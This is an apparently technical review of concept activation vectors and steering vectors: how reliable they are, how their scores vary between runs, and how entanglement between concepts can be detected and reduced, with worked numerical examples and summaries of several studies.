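In language models, a steering vector usually works better on some inputs than on others, so a positive average effect doesn't settle whether the output depends on the concept. Braun (2025) examined why the effect varies in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using the chatbot model Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. One question offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week.

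For each set, Braun made two versions of 250 questions, one with the answer that shows the behaviour appended and one with the other answer, and recorded the activations at layer 13 for both. The steering vector was the average difference between the two versions' activations, which makes it a mean-difference CAV. Braun then added this vector to the activations for 500 new questions and measured how much the gap between the two answers' logits changed.

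The average effect was in the intended direction, but about a third of the questions moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a paper from the same project, reports that about half the questions moved the wrong way for the six least steerable behaviours, and that some ways of building the vector gave a negative average effect. The share of questions that move in the intended direction is the large-step counterpart of a TCAV score, so a vector that moves two-thirds of the inputs that way would score 0.67.

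Steering had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way for behaviours whose training activations had higher agreement and separation. Agreement is the average cosine between the steering vector and the 250 individual differences that make it up. Separation is the distance between the average projections of the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of the projections.

Agreement matters because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) average to (1, 0), which is shorter than either. For the easiest behaviours to steer, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and for the hardest it was more than four times as long. If the differences within a set all have about the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector is about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and less than 0.25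 for the hardest. Braun did not rescale the vectors, so shorter ones also gave a weaker push, and part of the link between agreement and effect size may come from length alone. Length can't easily explain why more questions moved the wrong way, since a weaker push should shrink an effect without reversing it.

Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven kinds, some with an instruction to show the behaviour or with worked examples. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour had cosines ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, but they worked about equally well on average, and largely for the same behaviours. With some of the prompts that included an instruction, the differences agreed so closely that for most behaviours ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500. These CAVs were very stable, but they still did not steer better. So agreement predicts which behaviours are steerable,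 but raising it by changing the prompt doesn't make a behaviour more steerable. This may be because using the same instruction in every positive prompt produces a consistent difference that has little to do with the behaviour.

Braun also trained logistic regression and a linear discriminant on the activations, and both separated the two sets almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model represents these behaviours clearly along a different direction, because the projections came from the same 1,000 activations used for training. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear classifier can separate that many training examples almost perfectly whether or not the model represents the behaviour.

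Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the work to six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and to 38 datasets, including some on truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

‖ā₊ − ā₋‖² / (total variance of the positive set + total variance of the negative set),

where the total variance adds up the variances of all the neurons. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in every model, and it remained 0.74 across all the models after they accounted for differences between datasets or between layers.

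They generated artificial activations from a known feature direction, with other features as noise, to find out what the ratio measures. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the mean difference recovered the known direction. It was only weakly related to the number of other features (−0.33) and unrelated to the largest overlap between feature directions. They suggest that steering works better the closer the vector is to the true direction of the behaviour.

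Braun instead argues that some behaviours have no single direction to approximate, so even a perfect estimate of the average would steer badly. We can't use the artificial data to choose between the two explanations, because Bhattarai and Alhanai built a true direction into it. Random sampling error is unlikely to be the whole problem, since most of Braun's vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with those from 500 pairs. But a stable vector can still include something that accompanies the behaviour in every example. Both studies are correlational and measure choices between two fixed answers, which are easier to score than free writing but less like how people use these models.

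In a test of dependence, the share of answers that move in the wrong direction matters as much as the average change. If a vector for "patience" makes two-thirds of the answers more patient and the rest less so, the output depends on the vector, but the vector doesn't consistently increase patience.

### Comparing the estimates with measured effects

Sensitivity and steering both change the activation, but the most direct check is to change the concept in the input, measure how the model's output changes, and compare that with the change predicted from the CAV. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* points out another advantage of this check, which is that the same edited inputs can be used to test any number of models, while a step along a CAV can be used in only one.

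Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, built the first large collection of this kind for text. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that each rewrite changed only one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise). An edit could make the aspect positive, make it negative or remove any opinion about it. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Other people then rated all 15,089 texts from one to five stars.

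When two texts differ in one aspect, the difference between the model's outputs for them measures the effect of that aspect. When the food in the text changed from bad to good, the ratings predicted by BERT, a language model from 2018, rose by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in people's ratings. For service, BERT's predictions rose by 1.42 stars and people's ratings by 0.98, so the model gave service too much weight, which neither a CAV's accuracy nor its TCAV score could have shown.

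Abraham and colleagues then tested how well several explanation methods predict these effects for individual reviews. For TCAV, they used the sensitivities themselves instead of counting their signs. They compared the predicted and measured changes across the five star ratings using cosine distance, which is 0 for the same direction and 1 for unrelated directions. TCAV's distance was 1.00 for BERT, the same as for random guesses, and between 0.99 and 1.02 across all four models and three versions of the task. A simple baseline found another review with the desired combination of aspects and used the model's output for that review as the prediction. Its distance for BERT was 0.61.

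This result is weak evidence against TCAV because the test was hardly fair. The "food" CAV separated reviews that express an opinion about the food, good or bad, from reviews that express none. A step along it roughly means "say more about the food", and there is no reason to expect that to raise or lower the rating. TCAV also received no information about which change to predict, so it had to give the same answer whether an edit turned bad food into good food or removed any mention of food. The baseline did receive this information. The proper comparison would have used a relative CAV from bad food to good food, with its sign matched to the edit. The result does show that an analyst can follow the usual procedure, get a CAV with a sensible name, and learn nothing about the effect that the name suggests.

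*CEBaB* is also limited because its reviews are short, it covers only four simple concepts, and it relies on people to imagine what the other review would have said. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replace the human editors with an explicit model of how the concepts affect one another. In their data on job applications, gender affects education and work experience, which affect the candidate's quality. GPT-4o writes a personal statement from the resulting values. To change one concept, they recalculate everything that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and background details. Their other two datasets are interviews with nurses about violence at work and forum posts about symptoms.

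They scored the methods by how often they put the effects of two changes in the right order. Guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The best method averaged 0.74. Like the *CEBaB* baseline, it looks for a similar real text in which the concept has the other value, but it measures similarity with a network trained on the same task. LEACE, which erases whatever a linear classifier could read about a concept from the activations, did no better than guessing, scoring 0.46 on the symptom data, the only dataset where they could apply it.

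Toker and colleagues tested ConceptSHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the concepts, with vectors built the TCAV way. They did not test plain TCAV. In both examples they list for ConceptSHAP, it correctly identified only one of the three most important concepts, while the best method identified two in one example and all three in the other.

Some of this gap arises because the methods measure different effects. Changing an applicant's gender in *LIBERTy* can also change their education, so the result includes gender's indirect effect through education. Stepping along a gender CAV, or removing it, is closer to changing gender alone. Both effects are worth measuring, especially in a study of discrimination, and a method can estimate one well and the other poorly. The texts in *LIBERTy* are also synthetic, although their length and complexity are more realistic than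 those of the restaurant reviews.

For images, Rahman and colleagues made the changes with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from random noise. It had a setting for each of seven signs that doctors look for in skin lesions. They moved one setting from 0 to 1 while keeping the noise and the other six fixed, and measured how the classifier's output changed. This method identified the right sign for all 16 test classifiers, while TCAV identified it for 11. TCAV's five failures included all four vision transformers. TCAV was also less repeatable. Between melanoma classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, its rankings of the signs had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.88 for the rankings from the generated images.

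Generated images can also entangle concepts. When a separate model scored the images, the setting for pigmentation had raised the blue-whitish veil by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation itself by only 3.2. The measured effect of "pigmentation" is therefore the effect of everything the setting changes. Statistical significance alone is also weak evidence, since 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels gave significant responses too. Rahman and colleagues used those classifiers as a baseline. The pigmentation setting raised the melanoma output of all 15 classifiers trained on one large collection, by an average of 3.12 logits. After adjusting for scale, this was about four times the baseline response, which is fairly strong evidence that these 15 classifiers respond to something that changes along with pigmentation.

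### What a positive result supports

The example of stripes and grass shows that every test on the activation can be positive even when the conclusion is wrong. The "stripes" CAV in that example, scaled to length one, was (0.86, 0.51), where the second entry represents grass. Suppose the output for some class depends only on grass, so its gradient is (0, 1). The sensitivity to the CAV is then 0.51 for every picture, and the TCAV score is 1. Adding twice the CAV to the activation raises the output by about 1.03, while random directions raise it about as often as they lower it. An analyst would probably report that the class depends on stripes, even though changing the stripes would not affect the output.

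Painting out the stripes in a few photographs while leaving the grass alone would quickly reveal the mistake. Checking the code or collecting more pictures of the same kind would miss it, because the output does depend on the direction. Even a rough edit is worth making before acting on a TCAV score, as long as a similar edit elsewhere in the picture serves as a comparison.

If steering along the CAV at one layer doesn't change the output, the output may still depend on the concept through another layer, or through a direction that the CAV only partly captures.

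A positive result on the activations supports a claim such as "moving layer 13 along this vector raises this output for most of these inputs". Replacing "this vector" with the concept's name requires separate evidence that the vector represents the concept and little else. Without that evidence, steering with the vector may also change the output in unintended ways.

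## How much the results change between runs

Repeating the procedure with the same network, layer and striped pictures will usually give a different CAV, because the negative set is a random sample. Suppose that, in a layer with two neurons, the striped pictures have an average activation of (1, 0). The activations of the pictures available as negatives average (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 in each neuron, so the average of 25 of them has a standard deviation of 2/√25 = 0.4. One negative set might average (0.1, −0.4) and the next (−0.2, 0.3). Subtracting these from (1, 0) gives the mean-difference CAVs (0.9, 0.4) and (1.2, −0.3), which are 38 degrees apart. The sensitivities calculated from them will differ, and the TCAV score may too.

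### Testing against chance

Kim and colleagues dealt with this by repeating the calculation. They kept the concept examples, trained a new CAV against a fresh batch of random examples, typically 500 times, and calculated a TCAV score each time. They reasoned that a meaningful concept should give consistent scores. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, using

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs).

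They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. They divided by 2, which would lower a threshold of 0.05 to 0.025.

The result of this test depends heavily on the number of runs. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 30 runs, t is 1.1, which is not significant. With 500 runs, t is 4.5, which is highly significant, even though the average is no further from 0.5, the score for no consistent effect. Dividing the significance threshold by 2 is also too lenient for a broad search. An analyst who tests 20 concepts on 10 classes at 5 layers runs 1,000 tests, and at a threshold of 0.025 about 25 would pass even if no concept had any effect.

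Nicolson and colleagues compare the scores with those of random CAVs instead of with 0.5. They build each random CAV by separating one random set from another. They then use Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups of scores to have different spreads, to check whether the averages differ at a significance threshold of 0.01. The random CAVs usually average close to 0.5, because swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV and the sign of every nonzero sensitivity. But the two tests can give different results if some sensitivities are exactly zero. If 20% of the inputs have a gradient of zero, the scores of a CAV and its reverse add up to 0.8, so random CAVs average 0.4. In a test against 0.5, random directions would then appear to lower the output.

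A meaningless concept can pass either test, because every run uses the same positive set. Suppose the "concept" is 50 random pictures. Their average differs slightly from the average of all pictures by chance, and every run includes that same difference. With 50 new negatives per run, the mean-difference CAVs from two runs would have a cosine of about 0.5, and with 500 negatives about 0.91. The TCAV scores could easily be consistent across runs and far from 0.5. A stricter control would create many such fake concepts, put each through the full set of runs, and check whether the real concept's average score is more extreme than nearly all of theirs.

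### How fast a CAV settles

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, by Julia Wenkmann and Damien Garreau, works out how quickly a CAV stabilises as the number of random examples, N, grows. They measure its variability by adding up the variances of all its entries. For the mean difference, the result takes one line. If the concept examples stay fixed, all the randomness comes from the negative average, so

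variance of the CAV = (total variance of the random activations) / N.

In the two-neuron example, the variance is (4 + 4)/25 = 0.32 with 25 pictures and 0.032 with 250. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so using ten times as many pictures reduces it only by a factor of about 3.2.

Wenkmann and Garreau prove that a CAV from logistic regression follows the same 1/N rule once N is large, under four assumptions:

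- Random examples surround the average concept activation, so that a minimum share of them lies some distance away from it in every direction.
- The classifier's constant falls at a steady rate as the concept examples become a smaller share of the data.
- The weights approach one fixed vector as N grows.
- Extremely large activations are very rare.

The proof also needs to rule out occasional runs with errors large enough to dominate the variance. The third assumption matters most to an analyst, because the proof shows only how fast the CAV converges if it converges at all. The proof ignores any randomness in how the software trains the classifier.

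For the mean difference, the rule requires only independent examples with a finite variance, and it fits the language-model results from Scherbakov and colleagues well. Applied to the low cosines between their 8-story CAVs, the rule predicts cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories on each side, and they measured at least 0.91.

A concept set is usually small, and its sampling error doesn't shrink when the analyst adds random examples. Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets as random samples, which gives the mean-difference CAV a variance of

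(total variance of the negatives) / N + (total variance of the positives) / n,

where n is the number of concept examples. Suppose both total variances are 1 and there are 50 concept examples. Raising N from 50 to 500 cuts the variance from 0.04 to 0.022, but raising it to 5,000 only brings it down to 0.0202. At that point, repeated runs with new negatives would agree almost perfectly, because they show only 1% of the sampling variance. The other 99% comes from the 50 concept examples that every run shares. To see it, the analyst has to redraw the concept examples as well. Wenkmann and Garreau tried this with concept sets of different sizes, and larger sets generally gave more stable CAVs.

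### Why the TCAV score settles more slowly

A sensitivity is the dot product of a fixed gradient and the CAV, so its variance also falls as 1/N. The TCAV score's variance may not, because the score counts only whether each sensitivity is positive. If an input's sensitivity averages exactly zero across runs, it is positive in about half of them, however large N is. Wenkmann and Garreau use the term "borderline points" for inputs whose average sensitivity is zero or very near it. Averaging over a class doesn't remove this variation, because every input uses the same CAV. If 30% of a class's inputs are borderline and have similar gradients, their sensitivities tend to change sign together, and the score can jump by 0.3.

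An average sensitivity of exactly zero should be rare, but one near zero has almost the same effect at realistic sample sizes. Suppose a sensitivity averages 0.01 and has a standard deviation of 0.1 with 100 random examples. It is positive in 54% of runs. This rises to 84% with 10,000 examples and 98% with about 40,000. An apparent plateau in an experiment may therefore be a very slow decline.

### Experiments on four kinds of data

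Wenkmann and Garreau tested these predictions on photographs, film reviews and a table of personal data for predicting income, and on models that combine images with text. They varied N from 10 to 300, built 50 CAVs at each value, and repeated the experiment ten times. They fitted the curve a/N + b, where b is the variance that would remain with unlimited random examples. The table shows the fits for stripes, zigzags and dots at an earlier layer of ResNet-50, with the variances they imply.

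| Method | Fitted variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| SVM | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Mean difference | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

Judging by the sizes of these numbers, the CAVs probably had length one. In that case, the average cosine between CAVs from two runs is 1 minus the variance. At N = 300, two mean-difference CAVs would be about 15 degrees apart and two SVM CAVs about 60 degrees.

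Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance falls approximately as 1/N for every method. This overstates the drop for the SVM, where most of the variance remains. The standard software trains the SVM on the examples in random order, which may explain the remaining variance. This matters because the SVM is the default in the original TCAV software.

The variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant in most settings as N grew. The plateau was low for ResNet-50, where the fitted b for the SVM corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.06 at the same layer. At one layer of BERT, the standard deviation was 0.19 with the SVM and 0.15 with logistic regression, so a single run could easily give 0.55 or 0.85 for a score that averages 0.7. With the mean difference, b was almost zero at that BERT layer, so borderline inputs are unlikely to explain the whole plateau. Some of it probably comes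 from classifier CAVs that are still changing.

Other choices affected the amount of variation but not the general pattern. In the income model, a stronger penalty on large weights made the CAVs more stable, as expected, since it moves a classifier's direction towards the mean difference. The layer and the scaling of the neurons also affected stability, so a sample size that works for one network may be too small for another.

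For this reason, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend no fixed N or number of runs. Their advice depends on what the analyst needs:

- For a stable direction, as in steering or removing a shortcut, use the mean difference with as many random examples as the budget allows.
- For a stable TCAV score, average the scores of several runs with a modest number of random examples each.

A small pilot can help estimate how many random examples and runs are needed. According to the ResNet-50 fit, mean-difference CAVs need about 81 random examples to reach an average cosine of 0.9 with each other, and about 184 to reach 0.95. The variance of an average score is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so if single scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, getting the average to within about 0.02 takes (0.15/0.02)², or about 56 runs.

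### Replacing the yes-or-no vote

In α-TCAV, the smoothed score that Schnoor and colleagues propose, each input contributes a vote between 0 and 1,

vote = Φ(α × sensitivity),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and α sets how steep the change is. The α-TCAV score is the average vote. The table applies it to the five zebra pictures from the earlier example, with α = 10.

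| Sensitivity | Yes-or-no vote | Smooth vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| −0.02 | 0 | 0.42 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.00 |
| **Score** | **0.60** | **0.65** |

If the fourth sensitivity changes from −0.02 to 0.02, its smooth vote rises from 0.42 to 0.58. The smooth score rises only from 0.65 to 0.68, while the ordinary score rises from 0.60 to 0.80. A very large α reproduces the ordinary score, and an α near zero makes every smooth score about 0.5.

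The first of the two settings Schnoor and colleagues recommend is α = 1/τ, where τ is the standard deviation of the input's sensitivity across runs. The vote is then the probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive, assuming bell-shaped errors and no prior expectation about the sensitivity. The true sensitivity is the one an unlimited probe set would give. In the zebra example, α = 10 is the right value if τ is 0.1.

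The value of τ differs between inputs, but for the mean difference it doesn't require repeated runs. The analyst takes the dot product of the input's gradient with every activation in the probe set. Suppose these products average 0.5 with a variance of 1 for 50 positive examples, and 0.3 with a variance of 4 for 100 negative ones. The sensitivity to the unscaled CAV is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and

τ = √(1/50 + 4/100) = 0.245.

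The vote is Φ(0.2/0.245) = 0.79, whereas the ordinary score would count this input as 1. The ratio 0.2/0.245 is the statistic used in Welch's test, so the method in effect runs a significance test on each input. As with any such test, even a tiny sensitivity will produce a vote near 1 if the probe set is large enough.

The second setting imitates the average of s separate runs that share the same total number of examples. It uses α = 1/(τ√(s − 1)), which for five runs is half the first setting's value. In the zebra example, the small change would move the score from 0.64 to 0.66.

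### One large run or several small ones

The two papers seem to give opposite advice on how to divide a fixed budget of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau split 2,000 random examples into different numbers of runs, and the average TCAV score varied less as the number of runs increased. Schnoor and colleagues recommend training a single CAV on all the examples and using smooth votes. The table shows what their model predicts for the score of a single input, with a budget that could be split five ways. The last column is for an input whose true sensitivity is twice its standard deviation under the full budget.

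| Method | Standard deviation, true sensitivity of zero | Average score, clearly positive sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| One CAV, yes-or-no vote | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Five CAVs, votes averaged | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| One CAV, smooth vote, α = 1/τ | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| One CAV, smooth vote, α = 1/(2τ) | 0.18 | 0.81 |

Splitting the examples makes a yes-or-no score much more stable. However, each of the five CAVs is noisier than one built from all the examples, which pulls the average towards 0.5. Splitting the same examples into 200 tiny runs would give the clearly positive input an average of only 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The score would be very repeatable, but the analyst would conclude from it that there is hardly any effect.

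The smooth vote with α = 1/(2τ) has the same average as five runs and about a third less variance for a neutral input. Schnoor and colleagues prove that, under their model, the smooth vote never has more variance than the split runs, for one input or for a whole class. The proof assumes the analyst knows the CAV's variability exactly, but in practice the analyst has to estimate it.

They tested this on bird photographs with labelled attributes, using ten attributes, ten species and three networks. They drew 250 probe sets at each budget (40, 160 and 400 examples) and compared one CAV with five smaller ones. The ordinary score from one CAV varied the most. The smooth score that imitates five runs varied the least and closely matched the average of those runs. The smooth scores ranked the concepts almost exactly as the yes-or-no scores did, so an analyst who only wants to know which concepts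 matter most may gain little from switching to smooth scores.

An analyst using the mean difference will do better with one CAV computed from all the examples and smooth votes at α = 1/τ. Someone who needs ordinary TCAV scores, for example to compare with published ones, should average several runs and report how many examples each run used, because that number affects both the average and its spread.

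### Repeatable scores for the wrong concept

More examples and more runs reduce random error, but they can't correct a bias in how the analyst chose the examples. In the stripes-and-grass example, a larger sample with the same proportion of grassy pictures would give almost the same tilted CAV every time. The TCAV score would vary very little between runs but would still include the effect of grass.

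In the bird experiment, some attributes are much more common in certain species, so the difference between all birds with an attribute and all birds without it partly reflects species. Schnoor and colleagues built a second reference CAV by taking the difference within each species and averaging the results. The share of a class with positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two references. When they judged the scores against the species-balanced reference, the error of some smooth methods rose slightly as the budget grew, even though the scores varied less. With more examples, the scores were settling around the value for the direction that partly reflects species.

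## Finding and reducing entanglement between concepts

If a "stripes" CAV also encodes grass, adding more examples or runs can't remove it. An analyst can find this kind of entanglement by comparing CAVs for several concepts, and can then try to reduce it. The methods for reducing it rely on different assumptions, and forcing CAVs to be orthogonal can make a correct CAV worse.

### Comparing CAVs with one another

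The usual first check is to compute the cosine between every pair of CAVs. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the Qwen3-8B CAV for warmth versus coldness had a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy versus indifference, and 0.850 with the one for care versus harm. The warmth CAV's median cosine with the other 1,035 CAVs was 0.163. The 19-degree angle between the warmth and empathy CAVs is small but probably real, because two CAVs for the same concept, built from separate halves of the stories, typically had a cosine above 0.99.

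Noise in CAVs usually pulls their cosines towards zero, which hides entanglement. If the errors are independent, two concepts whose true directions have a cosine of 0.9 would have a measured cosine of only about 0.4 with the 8-story CAVs of Scherbakov and colleagues. A low cosine is therefore reassuring only if each CAV closely matches a second version of itself. CAVs that share a negative set have correlated errors, which can make unrelated concepts look alike, so Nicolson and colleagues compare only CAVs built from different random negatives.

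Nicolson and colleagues also found negative cosines between the CAVs for red, green and blue in Elements, where each object has one colour. They suggest the network has learned to store the colours in opposing directions, so that "red" also means "not blue". But the choice of examples could produce this result on its own. Suppose a network stores k equally common colours at right angles, and each CAV is the average activation for pictures of one colour minus the average for all pictures. The CAV for red then points towards red and away from every other colour. The cosine between any two of these CAVs is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Consistent with this, Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative cosines with six colours than with three.

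### Testing a CAV on another concept's examples

The cosine between two CAVs can't show which one is wrong. In the stripes-and-grass example, the tilted stripes CAV has a cosine of 0.51 with a correct grass CAV, (0, 1), but the cosine would be the same if only the grass CAV were tilted. You can distinguish the two cases by projecting examples onto each CAV. Here, a picture of grass without stripes has a positive projection on the stripes CAV, while a picture of stripes without grass has a projection of 0 on the grass CAV.

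Nicolson and colleagues define a CAV for one concept as entangled with a second concept if every example of the second concept has a higher projection onto the CAV than every example without that concept. This is equivalent to an AUROC of 1, which real data rarely reach. The AUROC itself is more useful, because it also measures partial entanglement.

The test needs carefully chosen inputs. If, in the same example, half of the pictures show stripes, even a perfect stripes CAV would separate grassy pictures from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80 (counting ties as half), because most of the grassy pictures contain stripes. Using only pictures without stripes would bring the AUROC down to 0.5.

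### The red triangles

To see how entanglement affects a TCAV score, Nicolson and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on three versions of Elements.

| Colours and shapes in the training set | Cosine between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs |
|---|---|
| Every combination is equally common | No positive association |
| Only triangles can be red | Small and positive |
| All triangles are red, and only triangles are red | Almost as high as between two CAVs for the same concept |

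They then calculated TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first network, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers. In the second, red had a high score too. Yet triangles in the second training set could also be green or blue, so colour doesn't determine whether an image belongs to the class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 images with striped triangles in the 5,000-image test set.

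Even a small overlap with another concept can make a TCAV score misleading, because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose the "red" CAV is (0.98, 0.20), where the first entry represents red and the second represents triangles, and the output falls by 0.1 per unit of red and rises by 1 per unit of triangle. The sensitivity is −0.098 + 0.20, or about 0.10. If every image has the same gradient, the TCAV score for red is 1, even though more red lowers the output.

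Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably doesn't use red for this class. Perfect accuracy is good evidence that it doesn't need red, but red could still raise the output a little, since every red object in its training set was a triangle. Recolouring some striped triangles and measuring the output would show whether it does. It is also unclear how much of the entanglement comes from the network and how much from the pictures used to build the "red" CAV. Those pictures contained only combinations allowed in the training set, so in the second version they would all have shown red triangles. A CAV built from them would point partly towards triangles even if the network represented colour and shape in perpendicular directions.

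### Balancing the examples first

The simplest remedy is to remove the association from the probe set. When the concept is a suspected shortcut, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* recommends taking all the examples for its CAV from one class. For instance, an analyst could compare melanomas photographed with and without a ruler. If rulers are more common beside melanomas, comparing all pictures with a ruler to all pictures without one would give a direction that partly represents melanoma.

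The same approach works for stripes and grass. Among only the grassy pictures, the average with stripes minus the average without them is (1, 0), with no tilt. However, the analyst needs labels for the other concept and enough examples of the rare combinations. Some combinations may have no examples, as in the third version of Elements, which has no blue triangles.

### Forcing the CAVs to right angles

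Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjust all the CAVs together instead. They start with a mean-difference CAV for each concept and place the CAVs, scaled to length one, in the rows of a matrix C. Multiplying C by its transpose Cᵀ gives the table of cosines, with ones on the diagonal. If all the CAVs were at right angles, the other entries would be zero and the table would equal the identity matrix I. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences:

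L_orth = ‖CCᵀ − I‖².

For two CAVs with a cosine of 0.6, the table contains 0.6 twice, so the penalty is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. They add this to the original loss:

L = L_CAV + α L_orth.

L_CAV measures how badly the CAVs predict the activations from the concept labels, and pulls each CAV back towards its mean difference. The weight α sets how strongly the penalty pushes the CAVs towards right angles. At α = 0 the CAVs do not change, and at a very large α they become perpendicular vectors that may be unrelated to the concepts. The analyst can also give chosen pairs, such as the most similar ones, a larger weight in the penalty.

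They track progress with an orthogonality score, which for each concept is 1 minus the average absolute cosine between its CAV and the others. A CAV with cosines of 0.6 and −0.2 to two others would score 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. They also monitor the AUROC so that they can stop if the CAVs become worse at recognising their concepts.

The main tests used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, and FunnyBirds, a set of generated cartoon birds. CelebA's original CAVs fell into two blocks, one of attributes common among the men and the other of those common among the women. In FunnyBirds, Erogullari and colleagues created an association by giving 70% of the birds with a certain beak the same kind of tail. They trained VGG16 and ResNet-18 on each dataset and adjusted the CAVs for 300 rounds. In all four cases the CAVs ended up at or nearly at right angles to each other,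 and in most the AUROC rose at first and then settled slightly below its starting value. On CelebA with VGG16, the AUROC improved most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young".

They also tried values of α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ on CelebA with VGG16. Between about 10⁻⁴ and 1, the CAVs ended up at right angles to each other, and their average AUROC was slightly higher than without the penalty. Larger values lowered the AUROC sharply. This range may not suit other data, because L_CAV depends on the number of examples and the size of the activations.

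A stable AUROC is weak evidence that the new directions are correct. In CelebA, a moustache is a clue that the person is wearing a necktie, so a "necktie" CAV unaffected by moustaches could well have a lower AUROC on that dataset. Testing it only on men without moustaches would remove that clue.

### When right angles are wrong

The penalty can correct a tilt caused by the examples, but it can also create one. Suppose it moves two CAVs apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular. The table gives each direction as an angle from the network's own stripes direction.

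| Case | True stripes and grass | CAVs before | CAVs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular features, both CAVs tilted by the examples | 0° and 90° | 31° and 59° | 0° and 90° |
| Perpendicular features, only the stripes CAV tilted | 0° and 90° | 31° and 90° | 15.5° and 105.5° |
| Overlapping features, balanced examples | 0° and 60° | 0° and 60° | −15° and 75° |

In the first case, the adjustment recovers both directions exactly. In the second, it halves the error in the stripes CAV but tilts the grass CAV, which was already correct. In the third, both CAVs were already correct, and the adjustment moves each one 15 degrees away from its feature. The final cosine is zero in every case, so the analyst can't use it to tell which case applies.

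When features overlap, detecting a feature and adding it require different directions. In the third case, adding stripes means moving along 0°. A picture with only grass has a positive projection on that direction, so a stripes detector that gives it a score of zero must point along −30°, perpendicular to grass. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) therefore finds two vectors for each concept, a filter for detecting it and a signal vector for how it changes the activation. Its penalty pushes each filter toward a right angle with the signal vectors of other concepts, which lets two signal vectors overlap if the features do.

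### Neckties and timestamps

Editing images shows more directly whether the adjusted CAVs are useful. Erogullari and colleagues used a diffusion autoencoder, a network that compresses a photograph into a list of numbers and can generate a new one from an altered list. Moving the list along the original "necktie" CAV added neckties, but also moustaches and glasses. The adjusted CAV added the necktie with much less change to the face. The researchers show only a few example faces and do not count how often each CAV added something unwanted.

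In their second test, they trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair after printing a timestamp on 40% of the blond photographs and 0.5% of the others, so the model could use the timestamp as a shortcut. They also added a white box to half of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without. To remove this shortcut, they subtracted the part of each activation along the timestamp CAV before passing the activation to the later layers.

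Subtracting the original CAV improved accuracy only slightly on test photographs that all had timestamps, and reduced it considerably on clean ones. Erogullari and colleagues call this collateral damage, because the subtraction also removes useful concepts that overlap with the CAV. One of these was probably blond hair, since nearly all the timestamps were on photographs of blond people. The adjusted CAV gave good accuracy on both sets.

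This is good evidence that the adjustment can help with editing, though it comes from one network and one artificial shortcut. It would be more convincing if it included a comparison with a timestamp CAV built only from blond photographs, which may avoid much of the damage without any penalty.

### ICON: dividing up the variance

*ICON decomposition* measures how much each concept contributes to a layer after accounting for the others, without forcing them to be disentangled. The analyst supplies activations, labels for all the available concepts, and the outcome the network predicts. ICON then works in two steps.

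- It finds a weighted sum of neurons and a weighted sum of concepts that vary together as much as possible. It subtracts what these explain and looks for another pair, until a new pair adds less than 1%. A statistical method called partial least squares does this.
- It divides the variance that the concepts explain in each sum of neurons. The concept with the largest weight gets everything it can explain, the next gets whatever it can add, and so on.

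Suppose a person's sex alone explains 40% of the variance in one of these sums of neurons, income alone explains 15%, and the two together explain 42%. If sex has the larger weight, it gets 40% and income gets the remaining 2%. If income went first, it would get 15% and sex would get 27%. We can't tell from the data which concept should get the shared 13%. ICON assigns it to the stronger concept by convention, to avoid flagging concepts that are only correlated with the one that matters. But if the network represents both, the weaker concept will get too little.

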